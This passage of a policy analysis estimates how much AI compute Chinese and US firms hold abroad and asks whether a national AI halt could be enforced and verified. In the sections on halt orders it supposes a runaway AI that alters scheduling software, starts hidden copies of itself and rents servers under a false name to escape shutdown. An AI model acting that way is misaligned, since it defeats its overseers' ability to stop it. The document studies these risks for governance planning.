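Washington could nevertheless use the rule to prepare for an emergency. BIS can attach conditions to its licences. One condition could require an operator to suspend a Chinese customer's jobs within two hours of an official notice, keep the usage logs and let an inspector confirm that the machines had stopped. BIS could test this with short drills. An operator that had practised the procedure and wanted to keep its licence would probably obey much faster than one that received an unexpected call from a foreign government.

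Such a condition would bind only operators that get a licence. If BIS refuses nearly every application, Chinese customers will leave or hide, and almost no operator will have agreed to stop them on request. A government that cared mainly about being able to halt AI might therefore license some large rentals that a government concerned only with slowing China would refuse.

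## How much compute each country has beyond its own reach

The more chips Chinese companies rent abroad, the more a power to suspend foreign rentals would matter. No government publishes the number. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served customers headquartered in China, and none would say. Researchers therefore estimate it from chip sales, customs records and press reports. Most of their figures describe the end of 2025, when the leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide.

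The counts below go by territory, so they include rented chips whose users would obey an order from home.

### China's chips at home and abroad

ChinaTalk made the fullest count of China's compute in the spring of 2026. It added up the chips that China had imported legally, smuggled in or made at home and those that Chinese companies rented abroad, and arrived at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. A companion article gives the total as 2.7 million. The table uses ChinaTalk's figures except for smuggled chips, where it uses Epoch AI's estimate because that is based on more cases.

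| China | Low | Central | High | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 | End of 2025 | ChinaTalk |
| Made in China | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 | Mostly end of 2025 | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled in | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1,600,000 | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Rented abroad | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 | Spring 2026 | ChinaTalk |
| Total, if the errors are independent | 2,400,000 | 3,050,000 | 4,300,000 | | Calculated from the rows above |

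ChinaTalk gives a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million for its total. The ends of that range are almost exactly the sums of its four low figures and its four high figures. This is too wide for a 90% range unless all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. The last row of the table instead treats the errors as independent and takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which is a rough method for ranges this lopsided.

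The row for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and report their sales. Nearly half of that compute comes from H20s, which are slow at the arithmetic used in training but good at running models. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute. The conversion to H100e uses the speed listed on Huawei's datasheets without adjustment, but ChinaTalk doubts that the chips and their software reach it.

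Rented compute is the row with the least evidence. ChinaTalk assigned ranges to known projects in Southeast Asia and to American, European and other Asian data centres, added a multiplier for undiscovered leases, and ran a simulation. The largest single input is the cluster that Oracle operates for ByteDance, which ChinaTalk places in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Neither company has disclosed the cluster's size, but the rough forecast of 625,000 H100e would be about 60% of the central estimate of a million. The other leases with published sizes (ByteDance's through Aolani and in Norway, Tencent's in Osaka and Sydney, INF Tech's in Indonesia) add up to just under 140,000 H100e, even if Aolani completes its whole plan. The central estimate therefore depends on the Oracle cluster and on the allowance for undiscovered leases.

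The domestic rows are better supported. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share of the world's leading AI chips at just over 5% at the end of 2025. Its count leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and the smaller Chinese chipmakers. The matching items in ChinaTalk's count, legal imports plus Huawei's chips, come to 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8% of 20 million. The arithmetic agrees, but the two counts aren't independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI.

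### The check from the demand side

In the companion article, ChinaTalk tried to reach the total from the other end, by asking how many chips China's AI services would need. A different author did the work, and the two compared notes only afterwards. Chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and the rest would keep about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Chips that serve users stand idle for part of the day, so the author assumed that they work 55% of the time, and then added a pool of chips for training:

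237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000

431,000 + 128,000 = 559,000 H100e

The last step assumes that only a fifth of all the chips China has bought are in use, because others are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve:

559,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

If the share in use is 10%, the total becomes 5.6 million, and if it is 30%, 1.9 million.

There seems to be a mistake in that last step. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of chips in use at a given moment, but the 559,000 already includes idle chips. It counts inference chips that are idle during the overnight lull and training chips that run for only about four months a year. On average, about 271,000 H100e are busy, and dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published figure.

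A more generous reading is that the 20% is the share of chips in service at all. The 2.8 million figure would then hold, but four out of five Chinese chips would be outside any working cluster. That is hard to believe when Moonshot had to stop taking subscribers and buyers pay smugglers up to twice the normal price. It is also unclear whether the result includes rented chips, because the calculation starts from workloads, which can run anywhere, and ends with chips that China has purchased.

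ChinaTalk admits that both articles could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out, which seems about right. Their near-identical totals therefore add very little confidence, and the supply-side count has to be judged on its own evidence.

### A floor of 670,000 and a ceiling of nine million

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, took up the rented compute alone and set bounds on it instead of estimating it. The lower figure, 670,000 H100e, adds up what journalists have reported Chinese companies renting. The upper figure, about 9 million, comes from subtraction:

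| Step | H100e left |
|---|---|
| Leading AI chips sold from 2022 to 2025 | 20 million |
| Less sales to China and to companies with no cloud business | 16 million |
| Less what cloud companies had set aside for US frontier labs | 11 million |
| After sorting through a leftover category of smaller buyers | 9 million |

What remains is every chip that somebody could rent. For Chinese companies to be using 9 million H100e, they would have to be the only customers of the world's commercial AI clouds, with nothing left for American banks, European start-ups or anyone else. The rent would also be hard to hide. At the rate in Tencent's Osaka contract, which works out at about $900 a month per H100e, 9 million would cost $97 billion a year, against about $7 billion for the lower figure. King thinks the truth is probably near 670,000, if the press reports are accurate. (The lower figure is not a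 strict minimum either, since some of those reports describe plans.)

Location data tighten the ceiling further. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an estimate from October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves 18% for everywhere else. Applied to the 20 million H100e of late 2025:

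20 million × 18% = 3.6 million H100e

If only 3.6 million H100e exist outside China and the United States, Chinese companies can't be renting 9 million in Malaysia, Japan and Norway. For them to rent that many, which is King's ceiling, at least 5.4 million would have to be in the United States.

Some of the compute China rents is in the United States, since King counts what American cloud companies can rent out anywhere, and ChinaTalk's simulation includes a range for American data centres. Neither breaks its figures down by country. For a Chinese halt, these chips are offshore like any others abroad, but the host state is the United States.

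ChinaTalk's central figure of 1.03 million also looks a little high compared with the location data. If nearly all of that compute were outside the United States, Chinese tenants would be using more than a quarter of all the AI compute in the rest of the world. That is conceivable, given how much of Malaysia's capacity serves Chinese customers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted US technology through clouds in third countries, so demand extends well beyond the big internet companies.

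*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note by the consultancy Rhodium Group, projects that the United States will have six times as much compute installed in 2027 as Chinese companies can use at home and abroad. The ratio would be twelve if Washington stopped remote access, smuggling and H200 sales. Assuming the American total is the same in both cases, those three sources would supply half of China's usable compute in 2027. In the table above, smuggled and rented chips alone make up 55%.

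### American chips by place and by owner

Nobody publishes how much compute US companies hold abroad, but Epoch AI has two related datasets, one on where chips are and one on who owns them. The 72% figure comes from the location dataset. Epoch AI can trace chips through customs records because almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, according to 蕃新聞's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026). According to the ownership dataset, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14.2 million H100e.

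The five firms could hold many of their chips abroad even though their 71% share nearly matches the 72% located in the United States. The 72% includes chips that belong to other owners, such as SpaceX and the cloud company CoreWeave, and the 71% includes the five firms' chips in Ireland or Malaysia. For example, if the five held 61 percentage points in the United States and 10 abroad, and other owners held 11 in the United States, both figures would still be correct.

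The two datasets also cover different dates and count differently. The ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, while the location figures run into 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases its numbers mainly on chip vendors' revenue, which vendors book when they deliver to their immediate customer. That customer can be a server assembler, which may receive the chip weeks or months before it is running anywhere. *AI Chip Owners* does not track where chips are located, and it notes that US hyperscalers (the largest cloud and data centre companies) fairly commonly build abroad. Customs records can't settle a chip's location either, since a server that enters the United States may leave again.

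The percentages still limit how much compute the five firms could hold abroad. Leaving aside the little they may have in China, the most they could hold is 18% of the world's total, which is all the compute outside the two countries. The minimum can be estimated using SpaceX's AI developer, SpaceXAI, which used about 615,000 H100e at the end of 2025, or 3% of the world's total. If all of that was in the United States, the remaining compute there is 69% of the world's total. The five firms hold 71%, so at least 2% of the world's total must be theirs and abroad.

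Between those limits, everything depends on the remaining owners, meaning CoreWeave, smaller clouds, foreign companies and governments. Outside China they hold about 16% of world compute:

90% − 71% − 3% = 16%

If half of that is outside the United States, it accounts for 8 of the 18 points, and the five American firms account for the other 10.

| United States | Low | Central | High | Date | Source |
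|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned by the five firms, anywhere | – | 14,200,000 | – | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Their chips outside the US and China | 400,000 | 2,000,000 | 3,600,000 | End-2025 stock, 2026 location shares | Calculated from the two datasets |
| Used by the five leading labs, anywhere | 5,200,000 | 6,100,000 | 7,500,000 | December 2025 | Epoch AI |

An error of two points in either dataset would reduce the low figure to zero, and the central figure is simple arithmetic on an assumption. Some outside evidence supports a number well above the minimum. The Carnegie Endowment reports that US hyperscalers are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. At about $28,000 per H100e, the price of Aolani's hardware, that would buy 750,000 H100e, though some of the money will go on land, buildings and ordinary servers, and much of it hasn't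 been spent.

Ownership is also an imperfect measure of offshore compute, because the owner and the user are often different. ByteDance uses Oracle's cluster in Johor, but the cluster counts as American because Oracle owns it. Stargate UAE will probably count as Emirati, although OpenAI will use it. The Oracle cluster is also in the Chinese table, so adding the two countries' offshore totals would count it twice.

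### The leading labs and the rest of the cloud

A government that wants to stop frontier training has to reach the developers' own clusters. Most American chips are doing something else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated what five developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and serving users:

| Developer | Compute used | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
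| OpenAI | 1,743,000 H100e | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 H100e | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 H100e | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 H100e | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 H100e | 551,000–700,000 |

Together that is 6.1 million H100e, a little under a third of the world's total. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of it and rent from the big cloud providers. The rest of the hyperscalers' chips rank videos and advertisements, run AI features in search engines and office software, and serve outside customers.

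None of these developers publishes a list of its sites by country, but the largest data centres are a fair guide to where frontier training happens, and most of them are in the United States. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) describes Epoch AI's July 2026 list of more than 60 such sites, only three of them in China. The labs' offshore share is therefore probably below 14%, the central estimate for the five firms' whole fleet.

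The share of compute held abroad is about to rise a little. OpenAI planned to spend roughly three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. If its fleet also tripled, to about 5.2 million H100e, the first phase of Stargate UAE would make up 5% of the fleet.

General cloud capacity still matters for a halt on running models, because a chip in Dublin that ranks advertisements can be running an open-weight model a day later.

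### How long a frontier run would take

Totals say little about whether a given cluster could train a frontier model. For that, the useful formula is:

training time = total operations ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

Speed is what one chip could do at its peak, and utilisation is the fraction of that peak a real run achieves after delays in memory and communication. Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of the largest known runs of 2025, on the 90,000 H100e that ByteDance planned to rent from Aolani. An H100 peaks at about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ dense 8-bit operations a second, and 35% is a reasonable utilisation for a well-run cluster:

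90,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 6.2 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 8.0 million seconds ≈ 93 days

So the run takes about three months. If the engineers used 16-bit arithmetic throughout, it would take six, because the H100 does 16-bit arithmetic at half the speed.

Developers no longer say how large their biggest runs are. One rough estimate for late 2026 assumes that OpenAI used a fifth of its December 2025 fleet for a single three-month run. That run would use 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations, four times the 2025 scale, and the fleet has grown a lot since December 2025. The table applies the formula to both sizes.

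| Cluster | H100e | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 2 × 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest rental allowed without a US licence | 760 | 30 years | 120 years |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | About 5,750 | 4 years | 16 years |
| Tencent, Sydney | 25,000 | 11 months | Nearly 4 years |
| ByteDance through Aolani, as planned | 90,000 | 3 months | 1 year |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 253,000 | 1 month | 4 months |
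| ByteDance and Oracle, as forecast | 625,000 | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |

AI advances too quickly for a training run to take a year, so the Aolani cluster would have been at the frontier in 2025 but probably isn't in late 2026. Among the Chinese leases with a published or forecast size, only Oracle's cluster could complete a current frontier run within months. A company might train somewhat more slowly across several sites, but it would still need sites of about this size.

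The formula covers only the final training run. Epoch AI notes that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, and it sees the same pattern at other labs. Developers can easily spread experiments over smaller clusters, so a site too small for the final run can still speed up the work that leads to it.

ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly train their best models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk nevertheless argues that Chinese companies probably can't use their rented compute for large-scale training because of latency, the delay as signals travel. That argument is weak because the chips in a training run, which have to exchange data thousands of times an hour, are in the same building, and an engineer watching the run from Beijing can wait a tenth of a second. A reader made much the same objection in a comment on the article, and added that Chinese restrictions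 on exporting user data are the bigger obstacle.

If anything, the rented chips matter more for training than their share of the total suggests, because so much of the hardware in China is old or slow. Count only the H800s (a version of the H100 that Nvidia sold to China in 2023), the smuggled chips and Huawei's best model in the count, the Ascend 910C:

116,000 + 660,000 + 499,000 ≈ 1.28 million H100e

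With 1.03 million chips rented, the offshore share of China's training-grade compute is 45%, or 57% if Huawei's chips are unsuitable for large runs. The share would also be higher if it excluded the many smuggled chips held in groups too small for a frontier run, and lower if it accounted for some of the rented chips being older models.

China has large domestic sites, but they have far less capacity than the American ones. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimates that Huawei's centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

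ChinaTalk's demand-side article estimates that all of China's AI developers together use about 298 million H100e-hours a year for training. Aolani's planned cluster, a single rented site in Malaysia, would supply 788 million in a year. The estimate is probably too low for late 2026, because it starts from DeepSeek V3, a December 2024 model that took unusually little compute to train. But even if the true figure were twice as high, the cluster could still supply more than all of China's developers use for training.

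If the rented compute were all Blackwells, it could run about 51,000 copies of Kimi K3 at eight chips each.

### How quickly the counts go out of date

The end-2025 totals are already out of date. Liang reports that the 60-odd largest data centres had about 12 million H100e in July 2026, or 27% of the compute deployed worldwide, which implies a total of about 44 million. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. Epoch AI reports that quarterly sales have recently grown more slowly, by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the end-2025 figure of 20 million H100e grew for eleven months, it would reach 60 million by the end of November 2026 at the faster rate and 46 million at the slower one.

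In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents (H100e) of the TPU chips it makes with Google. That is about as much as all the AI compute inside China at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips.

According to 蕃新聞, the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. If China's share stayed near 10%, the rest of the world got about 12%, compared with 18% since 2022. So the five American firms may be keeping a larger share of their compute at home, despite the Gulf announcements.

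The table overstates China's offshore share because it compares rentals from spring 2026 with domestic stock from the end of 2025, and smuggling continued in between. Replacing the 660,000 with 1.25 million, the middle of the plausible range for late 2026, lowers the share from 34% to 28%. New domestic production would lower it only slightly more for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese companies could also bring some demand home by buying H200s, though King notes that US licences reportedly cap these at 75,000 per customer.

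### The offshore share under each assumption

China's share of compute beyond its own reach is its rented compute divided by its rented plus domestic compute, counting smuggled chips as domestic. The United States' share is the fraction of the five firms' chips located abroad.

| Assumption | Compute abroad | Offshore share |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | | |
| Rented compute at ChinaTalk's low end | 600,000 H100e | 23% |
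| Rented compute at King's lower figure | 670,000 H100e | 25% |
| Central values throughout | 1,026,000 H100e | 34% |
| Central, but smuggling at its high end | 1,026,000 H100e | 26% |
| Central, but smuggling at its low end | 1,026,000 H100e | 38% |
| Rented compute at ChinaTalk's high end | 1,800,000 H100e | 47% |
| King's ceiling | 9,000,000 H100e | 82% |
| **United States, five largest owners** | | |
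| Nearly all other owners' chips are outside the US | 400,000 H100e | 3% |
| Half of them are | 2,000,000 H100e | 14% |
| None of them are | 3,600,000 H100e | 25% |

The most reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that a quarter to a third of China's AI compute is beyond its own reach, compared with perhaps a tenth to a seventh for American firms. American firms probably still have more chips abroad than Chinese firms rent there.

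The Chinese share is most sensitive to the volume of rentals. Varying that volume across ChinaTalk's range shifts the share by 24 percentage points, about twice as much as the full uncertainty over smuggling. Uncertainty about Chinese-made chips shifts it by 6 points, and uncertainty about legal imports by 2. Within rentals, much depends on the size of Oracle's cluster for ByteDance. If the cluster is half the forecast size and everything else stays the same, the central estimate of the share falls from 34% to 26%. Oracle knows the cluster's size, and Washington could require the company to report it.

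The US estimate depends on who owns the chips in countries other than the United States and China, which is unknown. For each 10 percent of the smaller owners' chips that are abroad, the estimate of the five firms' compute abroad falls by about 320,000 H100e. The five firms know where their own chips are, so the US government could replace the estimate with a count by asking them.

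## Whether a national halt is credible with compute abroad

A halt can fail because machines keep running, or because a rival government doesn't believe they have stopped. Compute abroad can contribute to both failures.

The table compares the main cases. The times it lists apply if whoever acts is willing to and, unless otherwise noted, knows where the machines are.

| Cluster | Fastest order | If that order fails, who acts at the site | Whose consent that takes |
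|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance on Aolani's chips, Malaysia | Beijing to ByteDance: minutes | Aolani or the Malaysian authorities: hours | Aolani or Malaysia |
| ByteDance on Oracle's chips, Malaysia | Beijing to ByteDance: minutes | Oracle, on Washington's order: hours | Washington, and Malaysia if it objects |
| Tencent in Osaka and Sydney | Beijing to Tencent: minutes | Datasection, or Japan and Australia: hours, or weeks if a court gets involved | Datasection, or both host states |
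| Moonshot's alleged chips in Thailand | Beijing to Moonshot: minutes | Thai authorities, once they find the site: unknown | Thailand |
| Large smuggled clusters in China | Beijing to the owner or grid company: hours | Chinese police: hours | Nobody abroad |
| Small smuggled clusters in China | Beijing to dealers and owners: weeks to months | Chinese police, after a search: weeks to months | Nobody abroad |
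| Megaspeed's missing chips | None until someone finds them | Unknown | Depends on the country |
| Stargate UAE, once it is running | Washington to OpenAI and Oracle: minutes to hours | Emirati authorities: hours | The UAE |
| Microsoft's chips in the UAE | Washington to Microsoft: minutes to hours | Microsoft's technicians or Emirati authorities: hours | The UAE, if it controls access to the building |

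Beijing and Washington can stop the offshore clusters they know about without anyone else's consent, as long as the companies using them obey. They need foreign help if a company defies the order, or if an AI system is out of control and the company can't stop the machines even though it cooperates fully.

### An order from Beijing

Suppose Beijing orders Chinese companies to stop training and running large AI models everywhere, including on chips that their foreign subsidiaries rent. On the central estimates for late 2026, these companies use about 2.6 million H100e in China, counting smuggled chips, and 1.03 million abroad.

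In the first hour of a halt, officials call the leading developers, whose engineers stop their computing jobs at home and abroad with the commands they use every day. The reported leases abroad total about 760,000 H100e if Aolani completes its plan and the forecast for Oracle's cluster is right. Most of the offshore compute could therefore stop before any foreign government heard of the order.

Over the rest of the day, police and grid companies shut down the largest Chinese data centres. Smaller sites take longer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, has published a draft treaty with a timetable for finding them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have officials locate every cluster above 10,000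 H100e on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. These are targets, and they assume that governments began tracking clusters before the treaty took effect.

Two groups of chips would still be running. One consists of smuggled chips whose owners keep quiet. The other is about 260,000 H100e of leases that nobody has reported, which is what remains of ChinaTalk's central estimate after subtracting the known ones. There are no data on how smuggled chips divide between large and small sites. As an illustration, assume that clusters above 10,000 H100e hold half of the 1.25 million smuggled H100e, that clusters between 1,000 and 10,000 hold another 30%, and that nine-tenths of the unreported rented compute stops by day 10. The residual compute is then:

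Day 1: 1.25 million × 50% + 260,000 ≈ 885,000 H100e, or 24% of the total

Day 10: 1.25 million × 20% + 26,000 ≈ 276,000 H100e, or 8%

Most of the compute still running after China orders a halt is inside the country on the first day, and nearly all of it is by the tenth day. If companies obey the order, chips hidden inside the country are a bigger problem for Beijing than chips rented abroad.

That changes if a model on ByteDance's rented chips is acting against its operators. The model may have altered the job-scheduling software or started copies of itself under accounts the engineers don't know about. Someone then has to cut the power or disconnect the servers at each site. Chinese police can do this within hours in China, but Beijing has to ask others to do it abroad.

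ByteDance could tell Beijing within minutes where it leases compute. Beijing's most useful call would then be to Washington, which could order Oracle to shut down its cluster that day. Beijing would next call Malaysia and the other host states. Malaysia acted against Megaspeed about a day after Washington's formal measure, but there is no comparable evidence of how fast it would act for Beijing. The table shows how much rented compute abroad would keep running, excluding smuggled chips in China.

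| Who helps Beijing | Still running abroad | Share of all compute used by Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,026,000 H100e | 28% |
| Washington orders Oracle to shut down | About 400,000 H100e | 11% |
| Operators or host states also stop the other reported leases | About 260,000 H100e | 7% |

### An order from Washington

On the central estimate, the five largest American owners had 2 million of their 14.2 million H100e abroad at the end of 2025. They operate most of these machines themselves, which makes a halt simpler. In the first hour, OpenAI and Google could end training jobs in every country where they run them, and the cloud companies could start shutting down foreign servers remotely. They wouldn't need the host states' consent, because a company can normally switch off its own hardware.

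American courts are a more likely source of delay, because a company could ask a judge within the first day to suspend the order. If the judge agreed, the companies could keep all 14.2 million H100e, most of it in the United States, running for days or weeks.

If the order stands and the companies obey, the five firms' residual compute is close to zero after a day. Once Stargate UAE's first phase is running, the main risk abroad is that G42 restarts the 253,000 H100e that OpenAI would leave idle there. That is less than 2% of the five firms' total but enough for a frontier training run.

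The effect on ByteDance would also depend on the order's wording. If the order covered every American operator, Oracle would have to shut down the chips it runs for ByteDance, which provide about a sixth of the compute Chinese companies use. Beijing might well see that as an attack presented as a safety measure. If the order covered only American developers, ByteDance could keep training on American-run machines while OpenAI had to stop, and American companies would surely object.

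If an AI system were out of control, US authorities could cut the power at home. Two million H100e abroad, or 14% of the five firms' total, would keep running unless someone acted at the sites. The companies' own technicians could switch off much of that by hand within hours, but they would need permission where someone else controls the building, as at Stargate UAE. If they stopped everything except that site's first phase, about 253,000 H100e would again be left running.

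These figures don't include copies of a model that have escaped to other companies' servers. A runaway system might use a false name to rent the eight chips that a model the size of Kimi K3 needs. Both governments would then have to search far beyond the developer's clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests preparing for this by securing data centres so well that model weights can't leave them, and then monitoring those data centres closely. That would be useful before an escape, but it wouldn't help find a copy that had already escaped.

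### Whether a rival would believe the halt

Even if every Chinese company obeyed a national halt, the US government might suspect ByteDance's Singapore laboratory of training its next model on chips rented under another name. If American companies had stopped too, that suspicion alone could persuade the US government to let them restart.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If only the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than six months because about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. Scher and colleagues guess that the United States would have about six months before a Chinese company caught up. On either estimate, a country that halts alone can't wait long for others to join.

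If both countries halt, each must be able to detect a secret advance by the other and restart its own work in time. In Gan's example, the agreement holds as long as each side has at least 6.89 months to respond. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a cheat could reach the frontier, and after 18.9 months the other side would have too little time to respond. Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a verified US–Chinese halt, calls for a much longer pause of five years. Gan assumed most of the inputs, so the figures in the example illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts.

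The window still gives a rough idea of how much hidden compute should worry a rival. A run of 2 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly a large run in late 2026, would fit into 6.89 months (18.1 million seconds) on:

2 × 10²⁷ ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 18.1 million) ≈ 160,000 H100e

Only one known Chinese lease is that large, and it is with Oracle, an American company. The unreported leases might add up to 260,000 H100e, but a developer would have to link most of them to finish the run in time. Washington therefore has less reason to fear a secret frontier run on rented chips than China's large offshore share suggests. It has more reason to worry about smuggled chips inside China, where a cluster of that size is possible and no foreign operator could report it.

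A government can command a parent company wherever its servers are, which is a good answer to doubts about whether offshore chips will stop. But a rival can't see Beijing's orders to ByteDance, so it needs evidence from the machines or from people who work with them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that owners of large clusters declare their chips and that users declare what they run on them. Inspectors would check the declared uses and look separately for undeclared ones. According to the paper, this method could verify rules including halts on developing or widely deploying a dangerous model.

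A lease abroad suits such a check. ByteDance would declare its use and Aolani its ownership, so a false statement by one could conflict with the other's records. Inspectors could treat an operator that failed to report a violation as complicit. In a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, by contrast, both declarations would come from organisations under Beijing's authority. Tan notes that US law also lets Washington collect intelligence from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Washington might use that power to check whether ByteDance had stopped using Oracle's cluster.

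These checks are weaker when the tenant hides behind an intermediary. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. The first three need much more development. A violator will also look for the check that is easiest to evade, so careful monitoring of Aolani wouldn't make up for a poor search for undeclared clusters.

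An American halt would pose a different problem for Beijing, because most American compute is in the United States, where Beijing has no independent operator to ask about compliance. Bringing the remaining chips home from Ireland or Malaysia would do almost nothing to reassure it.

### How small a residue is harmless

A few thousand leftover chips can't train a frontier model in any useful time, but how much they matter depends on what the halt is for and how long it lasts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e. Most proposals are concerned with smaller clusters.

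| Source | Size of cluster | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | About 10,000 H100e | Satellites may miss smaller sites |
| Scher and Thiergart | About 5,000 chips | Several such sites could train one large model together |
| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of chips, used for months | Large enough for near-frontier development |
| US licence rule of November 2026 | About 760 H100e | Larger rentals to Chinese customers require a licence |
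| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100e | Larger clusters must be in monitored facilities |

Scher and colleagues set such a low limit because their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the estimated training compute for Kimi K3. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The 760 H100e that a Chinese company can rent without a US licence would reach 10²⁴ in about 15 days.

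Better training methods also make small clusters more dangerous over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. For a site of 10,000 H100e, which satellites might miss, the time needed to match a large run of late 2026 would be:

With today's methods: 2 × 10²⁷ ÷ (10,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 290 million seconds, or 9 years

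After three years of such progress: 9 years ÷ 3³ ≈ 4 months

That much leftover compute is harmless in a six-month halt but dangerous in a long one. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, although a research ban is much harder to verify than a shutdown. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searching for hidden chips will become impractical before other parts of enforcement do. Small sites look like ordinary buildings, and there are far more of them than large ones. Inspectors can still monitor or switch off the chips they already know about.

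The small-residue argument fails if the aim is to stop a finished model. Most of the methods Baker and colleagues describe are meant for thousands of chips running for months, and could miss a few servers running a frontier model. Scher and colleagues mainly propose restricting training, and acknowledge that a model already capable of catastrophic harm would require more invasive controls. Neither proposal would reliably find a handful of escaped copies of a model.

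### Finding undeclared chips

Under MIRI's draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100e. The register would list each cluster's location, the types and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Countries would update it at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and count broken chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction. The notice requirement would have helped with Megaspeed, whose servers may have moved after Nvidia counted them. But 120 days is a long time in an emergency. ByteDance's planned cluster at Aolani would need less time than that to complete a training run as large as the largest of 2025.

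Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could immediately start visiting declared sites, counting chips and installing cameras. Supply-chain tracking works less well for chips that have already changed hands several times. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners, and that is more than enough chips for a hidden cluster.

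Scher and colleagues suggest dealing with smuggled chips through sting operations, rewards for owners who hand chips over, and asylum for whistleblowers. They also suggest monitoring repair shops, which seems especially promising because Nvidia doesn't service smuggled hardware.

The 2026 paper *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* examines whether a country could train large models on the seabed and whether others could detect it through heat, sound or images. According to the paper, nobody had seriously investigated detection before. A company trying to evade a national halt would find it much easier to rent a few racks through a shell company than to build underwater.

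### What host states could demand

Host states have reasons to resist a halt. Tan expects them to object to lost revenue, damaged business relationships and American authority over infrastructure on their soil. A halt ordered in Beijing would raise similar objections, and Malaysia might ask for compensation before it cut off a paying tenant. At the rate in Tencent's Osaka contract, the rent on all the compute that Chinese companies use abroad is roughly:

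1,026,000 H100e × $900 a month ≈ $920 million a month

China and the United States could together afford the rent for a while. But the rent goes to operators, and a host government might want something else, such as guaranteed chip supplies or an exemption for local services. Negotiating these terms could take weeks, so it would be better to agree on them before an emergency.

Scher and Thiergart describe a technical compromise that could let data centres keep serving customers during a halt on training. Operators would limit the data links between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to answer users' questions but too little to train a large model. Inspectors would need access to the site, and the method doesn't help if the halt also requires models to stop running.

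The treaty proposals contain little on cross-border renting. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them. Seven include a register of chip locations, but only MIRI's draft restricts cloud access for countries outside the agreement. Its main text would still let outsiders rent chips in member countries, because inspectors would monitor those chips. A complete ban on renting to outsiders is optional. The draft includes a presumption of denial for chip sales to outsiders.

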